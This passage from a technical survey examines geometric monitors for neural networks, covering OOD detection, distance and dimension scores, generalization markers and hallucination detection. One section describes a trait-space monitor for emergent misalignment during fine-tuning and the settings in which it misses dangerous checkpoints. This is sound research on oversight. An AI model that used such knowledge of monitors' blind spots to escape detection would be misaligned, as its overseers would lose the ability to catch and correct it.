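The sheep is a case of misgeneralization. Grass was common in the training data, so any input that triggers the rule "grass means cow" shares a feature with much of the reference set, and its neighbourhood can look ordinary. The sheep could still stand out if the monitored layer represents its wool, even though the final decision doesn't depend on the wool.

Real classifiers rely on backgrounds. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) show an image-recognition system that tagged a cow on a pasture as "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the opposite mistake, in which a network may label green hills with no animals as a "herd of grazing sheep".

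### Out of distribution and out of model scope

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is right,

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

where Ω(x) is the true answer. An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, by contrast, comes from a different distribution than the training data, whatever the model answers. The training distribution is the same for every model trained on the same data, but each model has its own scope. If another classifier had learned the shapes of animals from the same farm photographs, the sheep in the meadow would be inside its scope.

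It is also hard to decide where a distribution ends. Guérin and colleagues brightened pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness increased. These figures do not show how bright the pictures must be to count as OOD. It is much easier to determine whether the network labelled a given picture correctly, if somebody knows the true label.

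Guérin and colleagues then tested how well a perfect novelty detector would catch errors. They could simulate one because they knew which collection each picture came from. In 18 tests with pictures from unknown classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of which were on ordinary pictures. When the OOD inputs were altered pictures of known classes, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

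In a test set of 10,000 original pictures and 10,000 brightened to the level where accuracy is 55.2%, the network gets 630 of the originals and 4,480 of the brightened ones wrong. A perfect novelty detector would flag every brightened picture and no originals. It would catch 88% of the errors but miss the 630 on the originals, and 55% of its alarms would be on pictures the network got right.

A perfect novelty detector catches a much smaller share of errors when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 1% of a million pictures come from unknown classes, the same network makes 10,000 errors on those and about 62,000 on the familiar ones, so the detector catches only 14% of all errors.

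Novelty tests are also a poor way to choose between monitors. In a comparison of six monitors by Guérin and colleagues, *Outside the Box* clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no clear lead in catching OOD inputs. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection generally did less well at detecting failures.

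Changing how a network is trained can improve one of these abilities while worsening the other. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network twice, once in the standard way and once on pictures with patches from other pictures pasted in. The network trained on the patched pictures was better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD, but its confidence was a worse guide to its own errors on ordinary pictures. They recommend scoring novelty and confidence separately, each with its own threshold, and accepting an answer only if it passes both. Adding the novelty score helped considerably when the OOD pictures were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar.

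### How well distance measures novelty

So far we have assumed a perfect novelty detector, but a distance score falls well short of that. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of test pictures correctly. They then gave it pictures of dogs and scored them by Mahalanobis distance, using a separate mean for each class. The AUROC for telling dogs from the known classes was 0.537, barely better than chance.

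The dogs' activations almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. To tell cats from airplanes and trucks, the network did not need to learn how cats differ from dogs. The classifier got every dog wrong because "dog" was not among the possible answers. The unfamiliar inputs and the wrong answers were therefore nearly the same set in this test, and the distance score failed to detect either. Confidence can fail in the same way. Another network, which Li and colleagues trained to tell cars from trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

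A detector can perform poorly because the activations lack the necessary information or because its score doesn't use that information well. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from activations labelled as familiar or OOD. A deployed monitor doesn't have such labels, so the oracle's performance on new examples indicates the best that any detector could do with the same activations. The team used four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and three OOD collections, including one of textures and one of plants and animals.

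They also gave the Mahalanobis score some help. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, to the familiar and OOD inputs together. They then kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. If A_M is the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis score, A_S the AUROC after this selection and A_O that of the oracle, then the error of the ordinary score splits into three parts:

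1 − A_M = (1 − A_O) + (A_S − A_M) + (A_O − A_S).

The term 1 − A_O is the error from indistinguishable features, where familiar and OOD activations overlap so much that even the oracle cannot fully separate them. The term A_S − A_M is the error from irrelevant features, which are directions that add noise to the distance without helping to detect these OOD inputs. The last term covers everything else. With invented values of 0.75 for A_M, 0.87 for A_S and 0.90 for A_O, the total error of 0.25 would consist of 0.10 from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant ones and 0.03 from other causes.

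In the real tests, selecting the right directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. The activations often contained much of the necessary information, but the distance score obscured it.

Mahalanobis distance can miss a shift in one direction when activations vary in many others. Suppose that activations vary independently in d directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that OOD inputs differ from familiar ones only by a shift of 3 in one direction. The shift adds 9 on average to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which has a standard deviation of √(2d) for familiar inputs. With one direction, the AUROC is about 0.97. With 768 directions, the standard deviation is about 39, much larger than the average increase of 9, and the AUROC falls to about 0.56. Straight-line distances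 to neighbours have the same weakness because they also add up differences over all coordinates.

Which directions are worth keeping depends on the inputs the monitor will receive. Li and colleagues found that the directions chosen for one OOD collection made detection of the other two worse. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the same problem by fitting linear detectors to activations using known OOD pictures. For networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, detectors fitted with other pictures from the same OOD collection had an average AUROC of 0.945. Those fitted only with different OOD collections averaged 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score that needed no OOD data. The fitted detectors had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. On ImageNet, the fitted detector's AUROC also fell on unseen collections, from 0.989 to 0.917, but it stayed above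 the unfitted score's 0.891.

The oracle estimates the limit but doesn't strictly bound it, because a curved boundary can separate groups that a linear classifier cannot. The difference may be small in practice. When Lee and Kang replaced their linear fit on ImageNet with a small neural network, the AUROC on familiar OOD collections rose only from 0.989 to 0.991. Larger models help, but the improvement is slow. Li and colleagues found that even with a very large vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, indistinguishable features caused an error of more than 5% on their hardest collection.

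Li and colleagues judge detectors by whether they flag unfamiliar inputs, so some of the misses they count may be harmless. One of their tests used a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Confidence scores missed at least 95% of the OOD examples, which were sentence pairs based on image captions. But the task and the three possible answers were the same for those pairs, and the model may have answered many of them correctly.

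### When the background is the shortcut

The dogs went undetected because the network had not learned enough about animals. In the cow example, the network has also learned to rely on the background. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested that situation in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with 70% of each group pictured against the matching background. Their OOD inputs were either scenes of land and water without these birds or unrelated pictures, such as house numbers. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary bird pictures, the Mahalanobis score caught 99.2% of the unrelated pictures but only 30.7% of the scenes. In a related test, the network labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds.

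However, a shortcut feature does not always make an unfamiliar input hard to detect. In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) tested nearest-neighbour distance on several collections of such inputs. The AUROC was 0.986 for scenes without birds, 0.774 for pictures that contained only a telltale object, such as a bird feeder with no bird, and 0.545 for bald men in a hair-colour task where hair colour was correlated with sex in the training pictures.

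Detection may depend heavily on what the network learned before training on the biased pictures. Zohrabi and colleagues found that further training on the bird pictures generally made detection worse, especially for scores based on activations. A plausible reason is that a broadly trained network represents the shape of a bird, and training on biased pictures shifts it towards using the background instead. These models are all image classifiers. Later sections cover language models, with evidence from hallucinated answers and from detectors tested on known faulty heuristics.

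### Learning from known errors

Novelty is still useful evidence of error. In Guérin and colleagues' tests, the network was wrong about seven times as often on the pictures at the middle brightness level as on the originals. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2024) likewise says that models tend to do significantly worse on inputs far from their training data.

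LeVine and colleagues also found that novelty scores carry some information about errors on familiar pictures. They measured how often four detectors confused OOD pictures with familiar ones at a standard threshold. The rate was 11% to 37% when the network had labelled the familiar pictures correctly and 39% to 85% when it had labelled them wrongly, so misclassified pictures tend to look somewhat like OOD ones. This supports distance scores only indirectly, because LeVine and colleagues' own detector uses the network's output scores, not distances to stored activations.

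Developers can also use known errors when building a monitor, most simply by removing them from the reference set. Guérin and colleagues' network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, and many of these had activations far from the rest of their class. Leaving the misclassified pictures out when building *Outside the Box* raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of its alarms that were correct.

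Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, in *SENA*, keep the errors and use them to set the threshold. Their method builds a separate monitor for each class, which for "cow" would work as follows:

1. Run all training pictures of cows through the classifier, and store the activations of those it labels correctly separately from those it gets wrong.
2. Keep only the most typical of the correct activations, i.e. those in the densest regions.
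3. Measure the distances among these typical activations, and the distances from them to the wrong ones. Set the threshold one standard deviation above the mean of the distances in the range where the two groups overlap.
4. When the classifier answers "cow" to a new picture, average the distances from its activation to the typical correct ones, and raise an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

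SENA never compares a new input directly with the stored errors. Ferreira and colleagues tested it with a correlation measure on which 1 means that alarms match errors exactly and 0 means no relationship. SENA scored 0.38 to 0.90 on out-of-distribution pictures from new classes and 0.27 to 0.67 on altered pictures from known classes. Among five monitors, its average rank was level with *Outside the Box* on new classes and below it on altered pictures, so storing errors gave no clear overall advantage. Ferreira and colleagues also acknowledge that correct and incorrect activations can be very similar, with some incorrect activations closer to the correct ones than the correct ones were to one another.

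SENA would probably miss the sheep in the meadow because it stores errors by true class. The errors stored for "cow" are cows that the classifier called sheep, such as those on beaches. A sheep that the classifier called a cow would be stored under "sheep", and SENA does not use the "sheep" monitor when the classifier answers "cow". Storing errors by the classifier's answer would put such sheep under "cow", but this would help only if their activations differed from those of real cows.

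Zohrabi and colleagues use training errors to find subgroups within each class. They average the activations of each class and look for training pictures that lie closer to another class's average than to their own. They then compute separate averages for these pictures, so the class "cow" might have one for meadows and another for beaches. Across five datasets with misleading features, the distance to the nearest of these averages gave a mean AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.803 for nearest-neighbour distance. On the hair-colour task, the method's AUROC was only 0.616.

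To learn from errors, a monitor needs labels that show whether this particular model answered each stored input correctly. Knowing which collection an input came from isn't enough. An image classifier's training pictures already have true labels to compare with its predictions. Open-ended answers from a language model usually have no such reference, so a person or another model would have to grade them.

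Training data may also contain too few errors to learn from. LeVine and colleagues' detector relies on examples that the network gets wrong during training. As a network's training accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 88% to 98%, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.955 to 0.079. The farm classifier has a similar problem, because its rule is right about nearly every training photograph. Its developers would need graded photographs of sheep in meadows and cows on beaches, which they would think to collect only if they already suspected the shortcut. Needing such examples removes much of the appeal of a geometric monitor, which was meant to work without them.

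## Fragile models and failing inputs

The developers of the farm classifier might be able to tell from their ordinary training pictures that the network relied on too few features, without needing a photograph of a sheep in a meadow. Several studies look for geometric signs of this kind, but they use them to predict which model or checkpoint (a saved stage of training) will generalize badly, while a runtime monitor has to predict which input will fail. A score for a whole model is the same for every input, so every pair of inputs is tied and the score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 as a detector of bad inputs.

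### Class manifolds and their separation

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) measured activations in the penultimate layer of image classifiers, just before the final decision. The activations from all pictures of one class form a cloud of points, and the class manifold is this cloud together with the space between its points. The network can tell two classes apart if a flat boundary separates their manifolds.

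To measure how easily a boundary fits, Chou and colleagues project the manifolds onto random spaces with fewer dimensions. The critical number of neurons, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions at which a boundary still exists at least half the time. It obeys the formula

N_crit = P · D_eff / [Ψ_eff · (1 + R_eff⁻²)],

where P is the number of manifolds. The effective dimension D_eff is roughly the number of directions in which a class varies, and the effective radius R_eff is the spread of a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Both give more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. The effective utility Ψ_eff lies between 0 and 1. It falls when a network squeezes variation out of a class without making the classes easier to separate, and approaches 0 as each class shrinks to a point.

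With two classes, an effective dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, N_crit is 20/1.8, or about 11. If the dimension falls to 8 and nothing else changes, N_crit falls to about 9. Lower dimension therefore makes the familiar classes easier to separate. The evidence that low dimension is a bad sign comes from experiments with new classes, not from the formula.

Chou and colleagues trained networks from five architecture families on CIFAR-10, with two training algorithms, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. All the networks correctly labelled more than 99% of the training pictures and between 88% and 95% of the test pictures. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its activations to sort pictures from CIFAR-100, which has different classes.

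Networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 performed very differently on the new classes. Those with lower effective dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 tended to do worse, regardless of architecture, size or training algorithm. The same held when the new images came from ImageNet. CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted performance on the new classes only weakly and inconsistently. Chou and colleagues suggest that the fragile networks had overspecialized, keeping only the features that separate the training classes, as the farm classifier did with grass. This remains a hypothesis because they did not identify the features.

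The comparison makes sense only between trained networks of similar accuracy, because untrained networks also have high-dimensional class manifolds but generalize badly. The link with compressed manifolds did not hold when the new inputs were corrupted pictures of the original classes, such as noisy or foggy ones. In that case, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

### Twenty architectures with two sets of weights

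For a more realistic test, Chou and colleagues took 20 architectures from PyTorch, which offers two sets of ImageNet weights for each, an older one and a newer, more accurate one. If one set had both a higher effective dimension and a higher utility, by more than the measurement error, the team predicted that it would transfer better. Otherwise they made no prediction. They then trained linear classifiers on nine other image datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

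One of the networks, a small RegNet, shows the pattern clearly. With the newer weights, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 79.7%, but its accuracy on aircraft fell from 40.4% to 23.0%. Its effective dimension also fell, from 11.35 to 9.19, as did its utility, from 0.935 to 0.908.

The published table lists predictions for 14 architectures, and 13 of those predictions favour the older weights. The geometric rule was right in 92 of the 126 resulting comparisons (73%). Chou and colleagues report 37% for a rule that picks the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy, which matches 67 of all 180 comparisons, including those for which the geometric rule made no prediction. On the 126 comparisons for which it did, the accuracy rule would have been right 40 times (32%).

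The much cruder rule of always choosing the older weights would have done almost as well as the geometric rule, with 85 correct out of 126 comparisons against 92. The seven extra successes all come from the single architecture for which geometry favoured the newer weights. The geometric rule does seem to have abstained in sensible places, since the newer weights won 27 of the 54 comparisons without a prediction, if the 67 covers all 180 comparisons. The rule was right in 80 of 99 comparisons for convolutional networks but only 12 of 27 for vision transformers. Other geometric measures, including the participation ratio, scored between 62% and 76%, so the evidence supports geometry in general more than these two measures.

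### Low dimension in a class, high dimension at a point

A low effective dimension is a warning about a whole model, whereas people usually treat a high LID as a warning about a single input. These findings are compatible because effective dimension describes how members of a class vary among themselves, while LID describes the surroundings of one point, which may lie outside the class's cloud of points.

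Suppose a network has compressed the class "cow" so heavily that its stored activations lie on a straight line, one unit apart, giving the class a dimension of one. A new activation on the line, halfway between two stored ones, has its five nearest neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and its LID estimate is 1.2. If it moves three units off the line, the distances become 3.04, 3.04, 3.35, 3.35 and 3.91, and the estimate rises to 6.2. The input now has a high LID, even though the class is as compressed as before.

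In *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018) offer a similar explanation for mislabelled training pictures. If someone labels a picture of a cow as a sheep, training gradually moves its activation towards those of the sheep pictures. Its position still reflects that it shows a cow, so it is an outlier among its new neighbours and the dimension around it rises. They believe the same thing happens to images an attacker has altered. Their experiment measured only averages over many pictures, so it does not test whether this explanation holds for individual inputs.

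Chou and colleagues compared different networks on the same pictures, whereas a monitor tracks one network as it receives new pictures. A correlation across models can have the opposite sign across inputs within each model. In the farm example, a low effective dimension for cows might have alerted the developers before release, but they could not have used it to pick out the sheep in the meadow.

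Compression can even make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, studied neural collapse, in which the activations of each class shrink towards their mean. Across the layers of one network, stronger collapse correlated with better detection of unfamiliar classes (0.77) and worse transfer to them (−0.60). Tight clusters leave more empty space between classes but discard details that a new task may need. They therefore discouraged collapse in the main network to help transfer, and encouraged it in a block added on top to help detection. Their detector used the network's outputs, so the result may not hold for detectors that use neighbour distances. Still, an operator who chooses a model for its high class dimension could get one that transfers better but is harder to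 monitor for unfamiliar inputs.

Low dimension can also be a good sign for a whole model when the test inputs are ordinary. In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with increasing regularization (constraints that discourage memorization). The dimension of the whole validation set in the last layer fell steadily. Validation accuracy rose at first, then dropped while the dimension kept falling. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) also found that effective dimension predicts accuracy across 52 ImageNet classifiers, again with one value per model.

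### Dimension during training

A developer can also track dimension over time within a single model. Much of this work concerns grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Brown and colleagues trained 16 small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, which works with remainders. The last-layer dimension dropped as validation accuracy rose. Its lowest value averaged 8.53 in models that grokked and 16.16 in those that didn't.

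*Less is More* describes a similar experiment with addition, which tracked the mean local dimension of token activations from the training examples. Training accuracy was almost perfect in every run, so it could not show which runs would generalize. The mean local dimension rose at first in every run, then fell in the runs that grokked, at about the time validation accuracy began to rise. When trained on only 10% or 15% of the possible sums, the networks did not generalize within 60,000 steps, and the dimension stayed mostly flat after the initial rise.

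Local dimension can also indicate when to stop training. In a second experiment in the same paper, a model learned to track what users wanted over the course of a dialogue. Its validation loss, the training objective measured on held-out data, was lowest after 7,500 steps, but its accuracy on the task kept improving. Accuracy and mean local dimension both levelled off at around 25,000 steps. In a third experiment, a model learned to recognise emotions. The dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first pass through the data and then climbed to about 8, while validation loss rose sharply, a sign of overfitting. The model kept improving on rare emotions for a while, so the rise in dimension did not mean it was getting worse at everything.

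When Ma and colleagues replaced 40% of the labels in an image collection with wrong ones, the average LID of test images again fell and then rose during training, while test accuracy rose and then fell. With correct labels, LID only fell. They used the turning point as a signal to change the training objective before the network memorized the wrong labels.

Studies disagree about whether dimension falls before or after generalization begins. *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) counts dimension as having fallen once the participation ratio in the deepest hidden layer drops below half its initial value. In ordinary training this happened after 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but generalization took 250,000 to 500,000. Anyone who took the fall as proof of generalization would have been wrong for most of the run. These figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a typical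 run, in which dimension stays high until shortly before generalization.

Kazanskii then added a penalty to reduce dimension. In the best setting, the network generalized after about 7,000 steps instead of an average of 362,000, which suggests that the compression helps cause generalization. Too strong a penalty could prevent generalization.

In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) found the opposite order using the effective rank of the embedding, the table of weights that turns each input symbol into its first list of numbers. The rank kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after generalization. At the transition, two simple networks had effective ranks of about 46 and 48. With further training, one settled at about 12, while the other, which never fully generalized, stayed at about 42. A single early measurement would have missed this difference. Truong also found that when layer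 normalization, a common rescaling step, was added to a transformer, only 25% of the compression was complete at the transition, compared with 87% without it. Developers therefore need to check that the measure has levelled off, and cannot assume that a timing rule for one architecture or measure applies to another.

### Tracking traits during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, i.e. further training on a narrow collection, can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of that collection. After learning from harmful medical advice, for instance, a model may recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor that checks for it every ten training steps:

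1. Before fine-tuning, write five instructions that express a trait such as harmlessness and five that contradict it. Combine each with 30 questions, average the activations for each side, and take the direction from one average to the other.
2. Do the same for honesty, helpfulness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.
3. At each checkpoint, average the activations for 115 neutral prompts and record how far this average has moved along each of the seven directions.
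4. Give the seven numbers to a statistical model, fitted on earlier fine-tuning runs, that predicts the share of misaligned answers. Raise an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and three fine-tuning collections that were not used to fit it. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones (2.0%), with an AUROC of 0.989. A single combination of the traits accounted for 78.6% of the variation in how models moved, but a monitor missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when it used only this combination, and 24.0% when it used only the total distance moved.

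In a further experiment, Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the monitor merely detects that a model has changed. They fine-tuned models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same prompts about extreme sports. In one model, harmless training caused 72% as much movement as dangerous training, but the predicted rate of misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones. This is better evidence for premise 3 than the main test because the dangerous and harmless answers covered the same subject.

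The monitor gives little advance warning. Across 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the measured misalignment in 16, earlier in four and later in four. Its advantage is that it takes less computation than generating and grading answers at every checkpoint. Like a probe, it needs labelled failures. When the fitting data excluded both harmful advice and extreme sports, which left three of the four models with almost no dangerous examples, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.

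### When to recalibrate or withdraw a model

Chou and colleagues' measures are most useful before release, for choosing between models with similar accuracy. An operator could also respond to a low effective dimension by sending more of a model's answers for human review, though Chou and colleagues did not test whether this catches more failures. Their method needs inputs sorted into classes, and they leave extending it to language models as an open problem.

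Mean local dimension could help an operator decide when to recalibrate a per-input monitor. After an update, the operator could measure it again on fixed samples of several kinds of text and choose new thresholds for the kinds where it had changed. Only changes within the same model and set-up would be informative.

The trait monitor could help a company decide whether to release or withdraw an update. The company could run the 115 prompts on each new version and, if a version triggered an alarm, test its behaviour before releasing it. Repeating the check between updates adds nothing, because a model with fixed weights produces the same activations for the same prompts.

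The alarm threshold needs checking whenever the training method changes. Nghiem and colleagues mostly trained a small set of added weights. When they updated all the weights instead, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the old threshold missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. A monitor fitted on their smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint on a model with 14 billion weights, and refitting reduced the misses to 16.4%. Refitting did not restore reliable detection when the starting model was already misaligned, so the company would first need other evidence that its starting model was sound.

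## Evidence from errors in ordinary use

Question answering is a convenient way to test a runtime monitor because researchers can grade thousands of a language model's answers and compare the grades with measurements of its activations. These experiments involve no attempts to fool the monitor, so they test premises 1, 3 and 4: whether failing inputs leave a trace in the activations, whether that trace reflects failure rather than topic or length, and whether one threshold works in different situations.

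### Local dimension of right and wrong answers

In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang proposed that a high local intrinsic dimension (LID) is a sign that a language model's answer is false. They expected correct answers to have a low LID because such answers resemble ordinary human text, which has a regular structure. They argued that when a model makes something up, its activations reflect a mixture of the human-written question and the model's invention, which should fill more dimensions.

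They tested the idea on two versions of the model Llama-2, with 7 and 13 billion weights:

1. Let the model answer 2,000 questions from one dataset, and take the activation of each answer's last token in a middle layer.
2. Find the 500 nearest neighbours of each activation among the model's other answers to that dataset, right and wrong alike.
3. Estimate LID by maximum likelihood, and treat a high value as a sign of a wrong answer.

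They also tried correcting for uneven density by fitting a curve to the estimates from neighbourhoods of different sizes and extrapolating to a radius of zero. Of the four datasets, CoQA and TydiQA supply a passage that contains the answer, while TriviaQA and HotpotQA require the model to answer from memory.

For the smaller model, corrected LID had a mean AUROC of 0.746. The next best method was semantic entropy, at 0.694. It samples ten answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers disagree. A classifier trained on 3,000 graded answers scored 0.614, and asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.540. For the larger model, LID scored 0.764 and semantic entropy 0.736. LID also needs only one answer per question instead of ten. However, when the prompt included five worked examples, LID's lead over semantic entropy shrank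 to 0.01 or less, and semantic entropy scored higher on HotpotQA with the larger model.

These results support premise 1, but the signal is modest. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.746, a threshold that flags 5% of right answers would catch about 24% of wrong ones, and one that flags 1% of right answers would catch about 8%.

The signal may also be less local than its name suggests. Detection kept improving as Yin and colleagues added neighbours, and was best when the neighbourhood included nearly the whole dataset. At that size, the score depends on where an answer lies relative to all the others and gives little information about its immediate surroundings.

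Average LID rose from the first layers to the middle ones and then fell. Detection performance followed almost the same curve one or two layers later, so Yin and colleagues measure LID one layer after its peak. Schulte and Rügamer's proof rules out a real rise in dimension between layers, but the peak could still be useful for choosing a layer.

To test their explanation, Yin and colleagues gave the model the start of a correct answer and let it finish. When asked who played the title role in the Flint films, the model had answered John Cusack instead of James Coburn. Given the start of the correct name, it produced James Garner. LID at the last token was 4.79 for Coburn, 5.05 for Cusack and 6.98 for Garner. The mixed answer had the highest value, as they predicted, but a handful of such examples is weak evidence for the mechanism.

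As Yin and colleagues trained the smaller model to follow instructions, its average LID and accuracy both tended to rise, although within a single checkpoint higher LID accompanied worse answers. A threshold set before this training could therefore flag more of the improved model's answers even though fewer were wrong.

### A later comparison found much less

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared LID with other methods in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* and found that it did little better than chance. Its mean AUROC over five question-answering datasets was 0.530 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.558 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. On TriviaQA it was 0.50 for both models, whereas Yin and colleagues had reported 0.771 for the smaller Llama-2. A small neural network trained on 9,000 graded answers per dataset averaged 0.725 for Llama and 0.853 for Mistral.

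The two studies differ in ways that could matter. Wang and colleagues used newer models trained to follow instructions, and had another language model grade any answer that did not exactly match the reference answer. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer, although they report similar results with other grading rules.

Another difference is which part of the reply the last token comes from. Llama-3.1 often kept generating text after its answer until it reached the limit of 30 tokens, so the last token came from the added text. For example, its reply to a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality began with "no", then stated that both were American, and concluded that the answer was yes.

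Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison after cutting every answer to its first sentence. For Llama-3.1, this raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.875 for the trained network and from 0.531 to 0.749 for semantic entropy, but only from 0.530 to 0.584 for LID, so digressions cannot explain most of LID's weakness. The choice of layer may explain more, since LID performed much worse at the layer after its peak than at the best layer. An operator would have to grade answers to find the best layer.

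The studies' results also differ for trained classifiers, which did worse than LID in one and far better in the other. Because the rankings vary this much, an operator would have to test LID on the particular model and type of question before relying on it.

Wang and colleagues found dimension more useful for choosing the layer at which to place a probe. The probe, trained on labelled failures, then detects the errors. To choose the layer, they ran TwoNN on the whole set of answers at each layer and took the first peak in dimension that was not followed by a further steady rise. They argue that this peak reflects meaning, while a later and often higher peak reflects the wording of the next token. For Llama-3.1, probes at the chosen peak had an average AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.684 at the layer of highest dimension. Choosing the layer by the probe's validation loss worked equally well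 on these questions but took about three times as long, and it did worse on summaries.

### Three statistics and five kinds of fault

"Hallucination" covers several faults, and a score may respond to some and not others. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) examined three statistics that describe the cloud of tokens in a single question and answer. None of them is LID or needs a reference set.

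For a sequence of m tokens, let H be the table whose rows are the tokens' activations at one layer, and let λ₁, …, λₘ be the eigenvalues of HHᵀ. Each eigenvalue describes how far the activations extend in one of m perpendicular directions. The first two statistics are

hidden score = (1/m) · Σ ln λᵢ,

matrix entropy = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, where qᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ.

The hidden score measures the volume the activations span, adjusted for the number of tokens. Matrix entropy measures how evenly the activations spread across directions. If every eigenvalue doubles, the hidden score rises by ln 2 and the entropy stays the same. The attention score averages the logarithm of how much each token attends to itself when the model combines information from different tokens. High hidden and attention scores are supposed to indicate hallucination, and Yeats and colleagues treat high matrix entropy as a sign of it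 too.

The questions covered three domains: multiplication, the years of historical events, and counting how often a word appears in a list. Each answer followed a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." Faults were then introduced by changing the number, inserting a word such as "probably", answering a different question, repeating the answer with conflicting numbers, or stopping early. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read these answers but did not write them.

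With all three domains combined, the AUROCs for the most severe version of each fault were:

| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hedging word | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repetition with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

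An AUROC of 0.03 means that faulty answers almost always score lower than correct ones. A monitor that flagged high hidden scores would pass nearly all the self-contradicting answers and flag correct ones. To flag low scores as well, it would first need an estimate of the normal range, which differs between domains.

Length could explain much of the last two rows. Repetition makes an answer longer and stopping early makes it shorter, and every statistic moves in opposite directions for the two faults. Matrix entropy cannot exceed ln m, so its maximum rises with the number of tokens. If length is the cause, the 1.00 for repetition is little evidence that matrix entropy detects contradictions, and a monitor could count tokens instead. Testing repeated answers that agree with one another would help distinguish the effect of length from that of contradiction.

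### When one threshold has to serve several domains

The wrong numbers are the most relevant fault for detecting factual errors, since they barely change an answer's length. In multiplication, the hidden score and matrix entropy both reached an AUROC of 0.92 for the largest errors. In history they reached 0.69 and 0.56, and in counting both reached 0.53. The attention score did best in history and counting, with 0.75 and 0.65. Each figure comes from the best-scoring of the 32 layers, so a monitor with a layer fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

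Combining the domains brought the AUROC for the same errors down to between 0.56 and 0.60. Yeats and colleagues explain that the statistics differ much more between domains than between right and wrong answers. A short calculation shows how much damage this can do. If each domain supplies a third of the right answers and a third of the wrong ones, only a third of the pairs that the AUROC compares come from the same domain. Suppose also that the domains' scores do not overlap at all. In the remaining pairs, the domain alone then decides which answer scores higher, and the wrong answer wins half the time. The combined figure is

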